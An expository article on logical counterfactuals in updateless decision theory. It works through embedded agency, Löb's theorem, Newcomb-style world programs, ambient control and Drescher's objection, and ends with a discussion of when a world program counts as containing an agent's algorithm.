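# Logical counterfactuals as a test for an agent's algorithm appearing inside a world program

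## A deterministic agent inside a deterministic world

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be the case if a fixed computation returned something other than what it does return. Decision theorists use such claims to describe agents whose choices are the outputs of a computer program. The agent program, written A() or agent(), is deterministic, so it produces the same output wherever it runs. Another fixed program, the world program, describes a whole possible world, including anything in it that runs the agent's code. The counterfactual test checks whether the agent's algorithm appears in that world by supposing different outputs of the agent program and seeing whether they lead to different conclusions about what the world program does. If they don't, the agent can leave that world out of its deliberation. The test belongs to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai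 proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Its weak point is that it supposes different outputs from a program that can logically have only one.

### Finding a computation in a description of the world

Most formal theories of rational action start from an agent and an environment with fixed channels between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sends button presses and receives pixels, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. The paper's other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she wants to influence, which has no clearly marked input and output channels. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, and the environment may contain copies of her.

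The best-known theory of prediction, Solomonoff induction, is a theory for agents like Alexei. The predictor starts with every Turing machine (an idealised computer program) as a possible environment and favours short machines, giving a machine with an n-bit description the weight 2⁻ⁿ. After each observation it discards the machines that would have produced a different one and predicts with the rest. Soares (2015) pointed out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that this works only because the predictor is larger than any environment it considers. Limiting the predictor's size does not help much. If it considers only machines of limited length that run for at most t steps between observations, going through them all takes it more than t steps. Any world that runs the predictor therefore also needs more than t steps, so the predictor gives probability zero to its own existence.

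AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of Solomonoff's theory from prediction to action, has a related defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI is optimal for a class of environments that programs can approximate in a certain sense, but that AIXI itself lies outside this class. An AIXI agent therefore does not consider worlds that contain another AIXI agent. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, aim to state such failures exactly and prove that they occur.

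Naturalized induction is the problem of finding a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory for a predictor whose environment computes it. Soares asked which environments such a predictor should consider. Almost no Turing machines run its algorithm, so the obvious answer is those that embed it. He had no exact definition of "embed", however, and reported that intuitions about it had been difficult to formalise.

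Part of the difficulty is that an agent's own records consist of inputs and outputs, such as "this pixel is red" or "the chosen action is 2", while a physical theory is about particles or fields, and the run of a world program is a sequence of machine states. Nothing in the theory or the run is labeled "what the agent decides". A bridge hypothesis is a rule that ties the agent's inputs and outputs to particular events in a physical model of the world. For a robot with a single light sensor, the rule might be that the input is 1 exactly when the voltage on a certain wire exceeds two volts, and that output 2 is the starting of a certain motor.

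These bridge rules are guesses, and the agent has to weigh them together with its physics, because a crude physics with an elaborate bridge may fit the same observations as a richer physics with a plain bridge. If the agent accepts bridges of any complexity, a universe consisting of one stone can account for every experience, but if it insists on very simple bridges, it will infer a physical world structured like its own sensations.

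Searching the description for the agent's own source code misses cases that matter. A commenter on Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) gave the example of a world program that calls agent1() and agent2(), while the agent has its own code in a third form, agent3(). If the agent can prove that all three return the same value, its decision bears on that world, even though its source code appears nowhere in it. Text search works even less well on a physical description, since a brain or a chip can carry out a computation without containing a listing of it. The search can also produce false matches, since a world program may store and print the agent's source code without ever running it.

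Another approach, from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, is the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that determines roughly which computations a physical universe executes. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) instead defines the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent.

An agent can also affect the world through the work of computing its output. In a game that Soares describes, a box gives an agent one prize, or ten if the agent cracks it open. Cracking it takes a very large amount of computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys all the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. A test that varies only the agent's output will not by itself account for the effect of that heat.

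### Newcomb's problem as a program

Slepnev's set-up leaves out physics but keeps the agent embedded in its world. The function agent() returns an integer that encodes an action, and the function world() calls agent() and returns the utility of the outcome as a number. Both are deterministic, and agent() has access to the source code of both. Its task is to make world() return as high a value as possible, though its author doesn't know in advance which world() will call it.

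His example is Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle of decision theory. A person faces an open box with 1,000 dollars and a closed box with either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the closed box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already filled the closed box if it foresaw that she would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. With 1 for "one box" and 2 for "both", the story becomes a short program, given here in a slightly different form from Slepnev's:

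```
def world():
    prediction = agent()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return closed_box if choice == 1 else closed_box + 1000
```

The program's text explicitly calls agent() in two places, known as call sites. One represents the predictor, who foresees the choice by running the same code, and the other represents the choice itself. world() returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if it returns 2. Because agent() is deterministic, it cannot return 1 at one call site and 2 at the other. world() therefore never returns 1,001,000, for taking both boxes when the closed one is full, or 0, for taking only the closed box when it is empty, although the line-by-line arithmetic alone would allow both results.

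The program world() takes no parameters, so its text defines a single number, as the expression 12 × 12 does. A function such as "double the input", by contrast, can be evaluated at 3 or at 4. The agent's code is part of world(), and any influence the agent has comes through that code's role in determining the number.

Wei Dai suggested viewing the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's code as a subroutine. The agent's preferences about the universe must then be translated into preferences about how that program runs, and he left open how to do this faithfully.

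### How a program can have its own source code

Slepnev's set-up requires that agent() can read its own source code. A program can open the file that stores its code, but it can also get the code without the file, even though its text can't contain a complete copy of itself without being longer than itself.

The solution is to store a template, and to build the full text by inserting the template into itself. Programmers know this trick from quines, programs that print their own source code, and *How can basic arithmetic make a self-referential sentence?* notes that a program can just as easily put the text into a variable. In Python one line is enough:

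```
s = 's = %r; me = s %% s'; me = s % s
```

The part in quotation marks is the template. In it, %r marks a gap for a quoted copy of some text, and %% stands for a single percent sign. The last instruction fills that gap with a quoted copy of the template itself. After the line has run, the variable "me" contains the whole line, character for character. A longer program can do the same as long as its template covers the rest of its code. The same technique underlies Kleene's recursion theorem in the theory of computation, and Demski and Garrabrant rely on it when they let an agent program and a world program refer to each other.

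The agent can have the code without knowing what the code will output. It cannot find out by running itself, because the run would reach the instruction to run itself, start another run, and never finish. It also cannot, in general, run a world program that calls it. It needs a way to draw conclusions about a computation without running it, such as formal proof.

### Proof, truth and implication

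The usual choice of proof system is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include the principle of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of all numbers. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a machine can check it. For example, two of the axioms are x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′, where y′ is the number after y. Since 1 is 0′, the second axiom gives 1 + 1 = (1 + 0)′, which by the first axiom equals 1′, or 2.

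A theory of numbers can describe programs because numbers can encode the states that a program passes through. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, demonstrates that PA can represent every computable function. The formula "agent() = 1" is then short for the statement that some number encodes a complete run of the agent program ending with output 1. If the program does stop with output 1, PA has a proof of the formula, which in effect writes out the run. PA can then also prove that agent() is not 2.

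Truth and provability therefore agree for the outputs of programs that stop, but not in general. A statement of arithmetic is true if it holds of the natural numbers, and provable if it has a proof in some particular system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that provability is relative to a system, since anyone can make an unprovable statement provable by adding it as an axiom. For example, a program could go through all the proofs of PA, one after another, and stop only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, "the program never stops" is a true statement about numbers that PA cannot prove.

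The word "if" also has a special meaning in this logic. Under material implication, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So "if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100" is true just because 7 is odd, even though being even has no connection to being large. Mathematicians seldom notice this oddity because they use implications to derive new results from established ones, and an implication with a false first half can't be used that way.

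A contradiction has a more drastic effect because it implies every statement. Suppose we have both p and not-p, and let q be any statement. From p, it follows that p or q. Not-p rules out p, so q follows. In arithmetic, for example, multiplying both sides of 1 = 0 by any number shows that the number equals 0, so 1,000 equals 1,000,000. A system that proves one contradiction is useless as a guide because it proves every statement and its negation.

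### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. For PA, the unprovable statement amounts to the claim that a program searching for a PA proof of 0 = 1 runs forever. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove that its reasoning is free of contradictions. Schwarz's textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds that a system's proof of its own consistency would reassure nobody anyway, since an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

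Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system such as PA proves "if p is provable in this system, then p", it also proves p. Even taking statements one at a time, then, PA can prove that a statement's provability implies the statement only when it can prove the statement itself. Gödel's result follows from Löb's theorem as the special case where p is 0 = 1. If PA proved its own consistency, it would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove 0 = 1.

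The proof in Schwarz's textbook uses a sentence S, constructed much like a quine, that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then p". Assume the system proves "if p is provable, then p".

1. If S has a proof, so does "if S is provable, then p", because the two are equivalent. The system can also verify the proof of S, so it proves "S is provable". Together these give a proof of p. The system can follow this reasoning itself, and so it proves "if S is provable, then p is provable".
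2. Joining this to the assumption, the system proves "if S is provable, then p".
3. But that is equivalent to S, so the system proves S.
4. Having proved S, it proves "S is provable", and with step 2 it proves p.

An example closer to agents is a program that searches through all the proofs of PA for a proof that this very program returns 2. If it finds one, it returns 2; otherwise it goes on searching. The program does return 2, though one might guess that it runs forever. PA can prove from the program's code that if such a proof exists, the program returns 2. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves outright that the program returns 2, so the search finds the proof and stops. The logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. It is, and the program is a version of his question.

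Löb's theorem comes up often in this field because an algorithm that treats its own output as part of the universe creates self-reference, as Patrick LaVictoire explains in an introduction to the theorem that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New report* (2015). An agent that acts on proofs about its own actions can make a statement true by proving it. This can also lead to bad decisions, as in the five-and-ten problem, where a proof-searching agent takes five dollars when it could take ten.

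### One output, several suppositions

Suppose the agent in the Newcomb program returns 1, so that world() returns 1,000,000. To choose well, the agent should have compared this outcome with what would have happened if it had returned 2. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what this comparison can refer to, since a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment selects exactly one action. It is unclear which other actions the procedure "could" have taken, and how to construct an environment in which a deterministic part does something other than what it actually does.

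Alexei doesn't have this problem, because his game is a function of his button presses and has a value even for buttons he never presses. The world program has no such input. One could replace agent() with the number 2 at both call sites, but this produces a different program, and the method doesn't cover cases where the agent's code appears in the world under another name. Conditional probability doesn't easily solve the problem either. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, this becomes zero divided by zero for the action of returning 2 once the agent is certain that it will not return 2.

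Anyone who reads the program will accept that if agent() returned 2, world() would return 1,000, not 5. But agent() returns 1, so the material implications "if agent() = 2 then world() = 1,000" and "if agent() = 2 then world() = 5" are both true. PA can prove both, just as it can prove that if 7 is even, then 7 is greater than 100.

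## The test: suppose a different output and trace what follows

An agent needs a way to connect each possible output with one particular result. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai approached the problem from the position of the decision algorithm. The algorithm has source code S, receives a string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and has to return a string Y. The designer can't determine what to return just by running S, because the designer still has to decide what S should be. Wei Dai therefore considered the consequences of S returning Y on input X instead of some other string Z. With X fixed, S running on X is the agent program A().

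### Computational and logical consequences

The most direct consequences are in programs that call S with the input X, each of which receives Y instead of Z. Someone who knows such a program's code can follow both cases through the rest of the run and see where they differ. In the Newcomb program, they differ as soon as the variable "prediction" gets its value. Wei Dai called such differences the computational consequences of an output.

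He used the term "logical consequences" for a wider class. Suppose a program never calls S but calls another subroutine, S′, which always returns the same output as S given the same input. S cannot return Y unless S′ does too, so the choice of Y also affects that program's run. The relationship can also be looser, with S′ returning only the first bit of S's output or agreeing with S on only some inputs. If S′ returns the first bit, the program runs the same way whether S returns 10 or 11, but differently if S returns 01.

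An agent often can't tell which programs are related to its own code in this way, because finding out may take a lot of mathematics. Wei Dai assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that forms beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. He did not say how it works, and he called handling mathematical uncertainty an open problem.

He did say exactly where the subroutine fits into the decision. The designer gives S a list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, along with a utility function U that rates how all of them run. Let E₁ be a complete execution history of P₁, E₂ one of P₂, and so on. For each possible output Y, the subroutine supplies a probability distribution Pr_Y over lists of such histories. The agent returns the Y for which this sum, taken over all the lists, is largest:

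Σ Pr_Y(E₁, E₂, E₃, …) × U(E₁, E₂, E₃, …)

Wei Dai regarded both parts of this rule as provisional. He used expected utility maximisation as a placeholder until someone worked out how to treat mathematical uncertainty, and he did not expect a practical agent to go through every possible output.

### Worlds that the agent can ignore

When S receives input X, it may find that some programs on its list never call S with X and are logically independent of its output. Wei Dai says S can safely ignore these programs when it works out the consequences of a choice. It does not have to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the others, as it would in ordinary Bayesian updating.

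If U is a sum with a separate term for each program, then when comparing outputs the agent can ignore any program whose history has the same probabilities under every Y, because that program adds the same amount to every total. With other utility functions, the agent may still need to consider such a program. For example, if it wants P₁ to return the same number as P₂, it needs to find out what P₂ returns, even if its output has no bearing on P₂.

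Wei Dai used an urn example to show that an agent can get the same result as updating by ignoring the worlds its output doesn't affect. The urn holds five red and five white balls, which are drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Each order of drawing is a separate world. The probability the agent states after seeing one red ball affects its score only in worlds that begin with a red ball, because no other world calls S with that input. The second ball is red in 4/9 of those worlds. If the agent states p, its average score on the second draw is (4/9) log p + (5/9) log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 4/9. An agent that updated on the first draw by discarding the other worlds would get the same answer.

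The two methods give different answers in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with 100 dollars and learns that the coin landed heads. If it discards the tails world, paying can only cost it money, so it refuses.

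Wei Dai's program for the tails world, however, contains the call Omega_Predict(S, "heads"). The outcome there depends on a prediction of what S returns on an input that it never receives in that world. If the prediction is always right, an agent that pays has 0 dollars after heads and 10,100 after tails, an average of 5,050. An agent that refuses has 100 either way. With these figures, paying is better even if the prediction is imperfect, as long as paying raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point. The agent has to examine the code of Omega_Predict to estimate this effect. If the code always predicted a refusal regardless of S, the agent could ignore the tails world and keep its 100 dollars.

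### The test as a definition

Wei Dai gave a rule for choosing outputs and remarked on programs that the agent can ignore, but he did not state a yes-or-no test for whether a world contains the agent. The following definition is a reconstruction. Let R be a reasoner and W a world program, and let R(W | A() = a) be R's account of W supposing that A() returns a. Relative to R, the agent has a foothold in W if and only if R(W | A() = a) differs from R(W | A() = b) for some outputs a and b.

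For Wei Dai's agent, an account is a probability distribution over the ways W might run, while for Slepnev's agent, which searches for formal proofs, it is a statement about the value that world() returns. The definition requires a difference for only one pair of outputs, but a reasoner may have to try many pairs to find it. If a world gives a prize for the output 7 and treats all other outputs alike, comparing 1 with 2 shows no difference.

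The definition mentions a reasoner because the result depends on what the reasoner knows. A reasoner that knows little may give the same account of W for every output because it has not noticed that some subroutine of W computes the same thing as A(). A reasoner that knows all of arithmetic already knows what A() returns, so supposing any other output contradicts what it knows, and any account of W follows from a contradiction. The test is useful to a reasoner that knows how A() is related to parts of W but does not yet know what A() returns.

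### A predictor that runs different code

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, changed the Newcomb program so that the predictor no longer calls agent(). In the notation used for the original program, his version is:

```
def world2():
    prediction = agent2()
    closed_box = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = agent()
    return closed_box if choice == 1 else closed_box + 1000
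```

The agent knows that agent2() computes the same output as agent(), but the two programs need not be alike in any other way.

A commenter on Nesov's post asked why the agent should not replace the call to agent() with each possible action, run the world program each time, and return the action with the best result. In world2() the only call to agent() is on the line for the choice, so the prediction stays the same whichever number the agent puts there. The two runs give 1,000,000 for one box and 1,001,000 for both if agent2() returns 1, or 0 and 1,000 if it returns 2. Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 dollars in either case. An agent that reasons this way returns 2, agent2() therefore returns 2 as well, and world2() returns only 1,000.

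The counterfactual test gives a different comparison. If the reasoner supposes that agent() returns 2, it infers that agent2() returns 2, that the closed box is empty, and that world2() returns 1,000. If it supposes that agent() returns 1, it infers that world2() returns 1,000,000.

Substitution does at least show that the agent has some effect on world2(). In a world that called only agent2(), substitution would have nothing to replace, but the test could still apply.

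Causal decision theory, which compares actions only by what they cause, fits the substitution method well. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* describes how a causal agent might evaluate a world program. The agent spends a limited number of steps on each function and replaces any result that takes too long to compute with an unknown variable. One of these variables stands for the agent's own call, and the agent picks the value for it that gives the best final result, assuming some distribution for the others if necessary. A commenter asked how this would work in a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players run the same code, the world program makes two identical calls to the agent. Nothing in the program marks either call as "myself", so the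 commenter wondered whether the agent was supposed to pick one at random.

### Controlling a program without parameters

Engineers usually describe a control problem by giving the outcome as a function of control variables, then look for the best values of those variables. A world program has no control variables, and Nesov did not accept its calls to the agent as hidden parameters. The agent program is also a constant program, so anyone can replace each call with the agent's full code, and then no part of the world program stands out as the thing to adjust.

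It may then seem that the agent has nothing to control, since the code of world2() already determines what it returns. Nesov's answer is that the agent usually can't work out this value in advance. It knows some facts about the program and can derive others. Statements about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", are unusual because the agent can't normally derive them beforehand but can make them true or false by what it does. Suppose it has proved this:

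(if agent() = 1 then world2() = 1,000,000) and (if agent() = 2 then world2() = 1,000)

Nesov called such a statement a moral argument for returning 1, meaning that its proof justifies the agent in taking that action. One of the two implications will be true only because its first half is false. The implication for the action the agent takes has a true first half, so its second half must also be true. By returning 1, the agent settles that world2() returns 1,000,000. The value was always 1,000,000 because of what the agent's code does.

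Nesov named this kind of influence ambient control because the agent exercises it wherever something follows from its decision, not from one given location. Finding these places is part of the agent's work. *Ambient Decision Theory*, a wiki entry by Nesov and others, describes the theory as a variant of UDT that replaces the mathematical intuition subroutine with first-order logic, the ordinary logic of mathematical proof.

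Nesov also thought that a problem's description should not tell the agent which parts of the world depend on it. His third version of Newcomb's problem, world3(action), takes the agent's action as a parameter and still runs agent2() to make the prediction. The problem is the same as in world2(), but the parameter makes it tempting to treat the choice as the only thing that can vary. His remedy was to substitute agent() for the parameter, so that the program again has no parameters, and to work out every dependence from the definitions of the agent and the world. A supplied list of dependencies may be incomplete, and an agent that relies on it may never look for the rest.

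### Copies that no search of the text would find

One participant in a debate about these programs wanted the world program to keep a parameter for the agent's strategy, a rule that assigns a decision to each possible piece of information. The program must not refer to the agent's choices in any other way. A compiler could check this by looking for symbols that the program uses without defining them.

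The reply described a copy that would pass this check. Someone renames all the symbols in the agent's code and scrambles the rest. The copy runs in an interpreter on an emulated Linux machine, inside a web browser on simulated hardware that is also scrambled. The world program puts all of this in a simulated universe with a planet and a few billion people. Every symbol has a definition, and the world still depends on what the agent decides.

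The first participant objected that nobody could put such a copy into the world, because the author has to finish the world before the strategy exists. But the author only needs to copy the agent's code, which already exists, even if nobody has yet worked out what strategy it produces. The participant also pointed out that people don't get to choose how the real world is written.

Unlike a text search, the counterfactual test can in principle find the hidden copy, because the reasoner only has to show that some computation in the world returns what A() returns. But this may require reasoning correctly about the interpreter, the emulated machine, the browser and the simulated hardware all at once. If the reasoner runs out of time, it will treat the world as independent of the agent when it is not.

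Nesov had at first thought that UDT required the problem statement to specify where the agent was. Commenting on AlephNeil's (2010) *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, which tried to explain the theory to newcomers, he wrote that UDT did not search the environment for copies and would not detect another agent with identical source code unless the problem statement pointed it out. AlephNeil then asked whether an agent using UDT would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined a program T that merely had the same source code as S.

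Wei Dai replied that he had never intended to give the agent a list of its locations. In his examples, S stood for the agent's actual source code, which the agent knows through a quine-like trick. The agent does not explicitly look for copies or predictions of itself, but its reasoning about consequences is supposed to cover them. He admitted that this method apparently had problems he did not know how to solve. Nesov withdrew his comment and concluded that the search for points of control happens inside the mathematical intuition subroutine.

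### Drescher's objection

Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real*, asked in 2010 what justifies writing S in two places in a world program. His objection came from a puzzle he had devised for timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky's forerunner of UDT. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev traced his own set-up back to timeless decision theory through Nesov's ambient control and UDT. An agent following this theory draws a graph of causes and effects and treats its choice as fixing the output of an abstract computation. It then changes every point in the graph where this computation appears, or where another computation depends on it. Theorists later developed the idea into subjunctive dependence graphs.

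In Drescher's puzzle, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An infallible simulator determines whether the agent would take only one box if it saw the million dollars (statement D). A separate device computes whether the i-th digit of pi is zero, for some enormous i chosen at random (statement E). The predictor puts the million in the box if exactly one of D and E is true. The agent can't compute the digit, so it gives E a probability of 1/10.

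An agent that sees the million knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If it supposes that it takes both boxes, D is false, so E must be true and the digit must be zero. If it supposes that it takes one box, the digit is not zero. Its choice therefore seems to control a digit of pi. If it cared enough about the digit being zero, it would take both boxes for that reason, which Drescher considered plainly wrong.

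Wei Dai answered with a world program for the puzzle. Slightly rewritten, and without a bonus that he had added for the case where the digit is zero, it is:

```
def P(i):
    E = (pi_digit(i) == 0)
    D = (predict(S, i, "full") == 1)
    if D != E:
        return 1000000 if S(i, "full") == 1 else 1001000
    else:
        return 0 if S(i, "empty") == 1 else 1000
```

The agent ignores the fact that the box is full when it works out what depends on its output. E then has probability 1/10 whatever the output, so pi no longer appears to depend on the output. It appeared to do so only because the agent held its observation of the million fixed while varying the output that helps determine whether the million is there. The reasoner in the definition of the test must therefore not assume what the agent has learned from its input.

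Assume the agent takes both boxes when the closed box is empty. If S returns 1 on seeing a full box, the box is full in nine cases out of ten and the average payment is $900,100. If S returns 2, the box is full in one case out of ten and the average is $101,000.

Drescher found this elegant, but he thought that the trick lay in the rules for setting up the program. P uses S for the simulation and again for the choice, so a supposition about S automatically changes both. He offered a rival program P1, in which the simulator examines a constant program S1, and a similar program P2 with another constant, S2, which gives the opposite prediction. The average payments in dollars are as follows, if S1 takes one box and S2 takes both:

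| World program | S returns 1 when the box is full | S returns 2 when the box is full |
|---|---|---|
| P | 900,100 | 101,000 |
| P1 | 900,100 | 901,000 |
| P2 | 100,900 | 101,000 |

If S in fact returns 1 and S1 is the same code, P and P1 describe the same events and payments. They differ only in what would happen if S returned 2. Under P, the simulator would have predicted that output, while under P1 the prediction would have stayed the same and the agent would have gained 1,000 dollars whenever the box was full. A causal decision theorist reasons as in P1. Drescher agreed that P was the right program, but he thought nobody had explained why. He had already made a similar complaint about timeless decision theory, which he thought could be accused of assuming the desired answer without giving a basis for deriving it.

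The problem gets harder when the two computations differ. They may run on different hardware, use different algorithms, or agree only on some inputs and only after translating their outputs. Drescher asked how much agreement would justify representing both with the same letter.

### What the replies leave open

Wei Dai replied that S is a constant, the UDT agent's actual code, not a variable that the program's author can fill in. An actual AI would care about all possible world programs and would work out which one it is in by checking which ones call it with the inputs it has received. In puzzles like Drescher's, one assumes that Omega has given the agent good enough evidence to trust the description. This explains where the agent gets its world programs, but not how it decides which computations in them would change with its output.

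Another participant held that the choice between P and P1 belonged to the description of the problem, because a puzzle is underspecified if two faithful translations of it lead to different decisions. Drescher answered that the physical situation was fully specified. The description lacked only an account of what would follow from an output that the agent does not give, which a decision theory is supposed to provide.

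Nesov's approach, set out later that year, gives a better answer. If S1 is the same code as S, replacing every name with the code it stands for turns P and P1 into the same program. The choice of names then can't mislead an agent that works out all dependencies from this program.

The same difficulty arises in the agent's reasoning. Suppose that agent() in fact returns 1 in world2(). Both "agent() = agent2()" and "agent2() = 1" are true statements of arithmetic, and the supposition "agent() = 2" contradicts the two of them together. A reasoner must therefore give up one of them, and logic alone does not favour either choice. If it keeps the first and gives up the second, it concludes that the closed box would be empty and world2() would return 1,000. If it keeps the second instead, it concludes that the box would be full and world2() would return 1,001,000.

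Nesov's agent keeps the first statement because it knows that the two programs return the same output but has not worked out what that output is. Its good decision depends on how far its reasoning has got, since an agent with enough computing power to work out the prediction first would have reason to hold it fixed. Drescher turned this into a puzzle called "Agent simulates predictor", in which a powerful agent can do worse than one with limited resources. When someone remarked that the predictor was like a rock and did not depend on the agent's decision, Drescher replied that this was true only in UDT's own sense of "depend", and that the question at issue was whether that was the right sense to use for making decisions.

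## What the test counts as an occurrence of the agent

Drescher wanted to know how closely two computations must agree before a world program may use the same letter for both. If we assume for now that the reasoner in the counterfactual test always reaches the intended conclusions, even from impossible suppositions, we can ask which worlds give a positive result and whether "the agent is there" describes them fairly.

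A world runs the agent's algorithm if something in it goes through the same steps as the agent's code. A world computes the same function if something in it gives the same output as the code for every input, even if it uses different steps. A world depends on the agent's output if something in it would be different if the output were different. The test detects only this dependence. The table applies to a reasoner that knows how each world program is related to agent() but has not worked out what agent() returns.

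| What the world program does | Runs the algorithm | Computes the same function | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an exact copy and returns its output | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Calls an exact copy, then returns 5 regardless | Yes | Yes | Negative for the returned value |
| Calls different code that always gives the same output | No | Yes | Positive |
| Returns only the first bit of the output, or its opposite | Not necessarily | No | Positive |
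| Proves what the agent returns | No | For the inputs it can settle | Positive |
| Prints a digit of pi that also decides the agent's choice | No | No | Positive |

### Copies and equivalent programs

A world program that calls agent() and returns the result clearly contains the agent. If the program instead calls agent(), discards the result and returns 5, the outcome of the test depends on what the agent considers. Slepnev's agent considers only the number the program returns, which is 5 under every supposition about what agent() returns, so the test is negative even though the whole algorithm ran. Wei Dai's agent considers complete execution histories, which differ at the step where the call returns its value, so the test is positive.

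A copy may also run on a different input. If a world calls S only on "tails", an agent's decision about what S should return on "heads" may not affect that world. Later versions of UDT choose a whole policy, meaning an output for every possible input, so a single supposition covers both inputs.

Different code with the same outputs is a harder case. Caspar Oesterheld (2017), in *Naturalized induction*, used two sorting methods as an example. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, insertion sort puts each number in turn into its place among those already sorted, which produces 3, then 1 3, then 1 3 4, then 1 2 3 4. Merge sort splits the list into 3, 1 and 4, 2, sorts the halves into 1, 3 and 2, 4, and combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. The intermediate steps differ, but the results are the same for every list, because a list of numbers has only one ascending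 arrangement. If the agent sorts by insertion and the world contains a merge sort of the same list, the test counts the merge sort as an occurrence of the agent.

The reasoner has to discover this equality. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* assigns this task to a module called the Correlator, which searches for proofs, up to a certain length, that two pieces of source code are similar in structure and so return equal values. Such a module could recognise a copy with renamed variables. The two sorting programs have little structure in common, so a proof that they agree has to rely on the result each one produces.

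Oesterheld used merge sort and insertion sort to object to a pragmatic definition under which a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. He thought the idea pointed in the right direction, but the two algorithms always give the same output and yet have very different "subjective experiences" (his scare quotes). He also doubted that a single number could express how strongly two variables depend on each other, though requiring perfect correlation would avoid this problem.

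The agent is therefore present in the merge-sort world if "the agent" means the rule that assigns outputs to inputs. If it means a particular process of thought, that world contains a different process that produces the same outputs.

### First bits and opposites

A program that returns only the first bit of the agent's output may do much less computation than the agent does. Suppose the first bit encodes whether to accept a contract and the second encodes whether to sign in blue or black ink. A program can compute the first bit without computing the ink color. The test is positive for any two outputs that differ on whether to accept, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the program contains the agent, because it contains only part of the agent's decision.

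Inverting a one-bit output loses no information, so the test is positive for a world that returns 1 − agent(). It can still be negative for a world that contains this inversion. Suppose an opponent always plays the opposite of agent(), and the world pays the agent only if the two plays match. The world returns 0 whatever the agent does, so the test is negative, even though the agent's move determines the opponent's. An agent that cares only about the payment can ignore this world.

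### A predictor that proves the answer

A toy agent adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one by one and returns 1 if the total is even and 2 if it is odd. A predictor reads this code, multiplies 500,000 by 1,000,001 instead of doing the additions, sees that the product is even, and predicts 1. A reasoner that knows this shortcut is valid but has not worked out the total concludes that the prediction would be 2 if agent() returned 2. The test is therefore positive, even though nothing in the world has run the agent's algorithm.

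No sharp line separates this predictor from a simulator. A proof about a program can be a short argument, like the multiplication, or it can write out the program's state at every step, which is close to running it. The difference doesn't matter for choosing an action. A commenter on Oesterheld's post recalled Stuart Armstrong's point that it should make no difference whether someone merely predicts you or simulates you, in which case you might be the simulation.

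Whether the predictor uses a simulation or a proof makes a large difference to a causal decision theorist. Suppose she faces Newcomb's problem and thinks there is an even chance that she is the simulation. Taking both boxes then gains 1,000 dollars if she is real and loses 1,000,000 if she is the simulation, an average loss of 499,500, so she takes one box. If the predictor used a proof instead, she has no reason to think that she might be inside it, so she takes both. The test gives the same recommendation in both cases and doesn't require an opinion about who might be a simulation.

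### A shared mathematical fact

Suppose the last line of agent() computes the i-th digit of pi, for some enormous i, and returns 1 if the digit is odd and 2 if it is even. Someone who has never heard of the agent writes a world program that prints the same digit. The reasoner infers that the world prints an odd digit if agent() returns 1 and an even digit if it returns 2, so the test is positive. Few people would say that the agent is in that world, because the world only contains a routine for computing pi that the agent also uses.

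In Drescher's puzzle, the agent's apparent control over pi disappeared once it set aside its observation of the million dollars. That remedy doesn't work here because the agent's code links its choice to the digit of pi. The form of the inference doesn't explain the intuition that the choice depends on pi but not the reverse, because the facts it uses are symmetrical in both cases. In Nesov's world2(), the reasoner knew that agent() and agent2() return the same value, and here it knows that agent() returns 1 exactly when the digit is odd.

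Supposing a change in the agent's code instead of its output would distinguish the digit from a predictor that reads the code, but it fails for twins. If someone swapped the 1 and the 2 in the last line of agent(), the digit would stay the same, while the predictor would change its prediction. But if two players in a prisoner's dilemma have separate copies of the same code, editing one copy leaves the other as it was, which removes the dependence that gave them a reason to cooperate.

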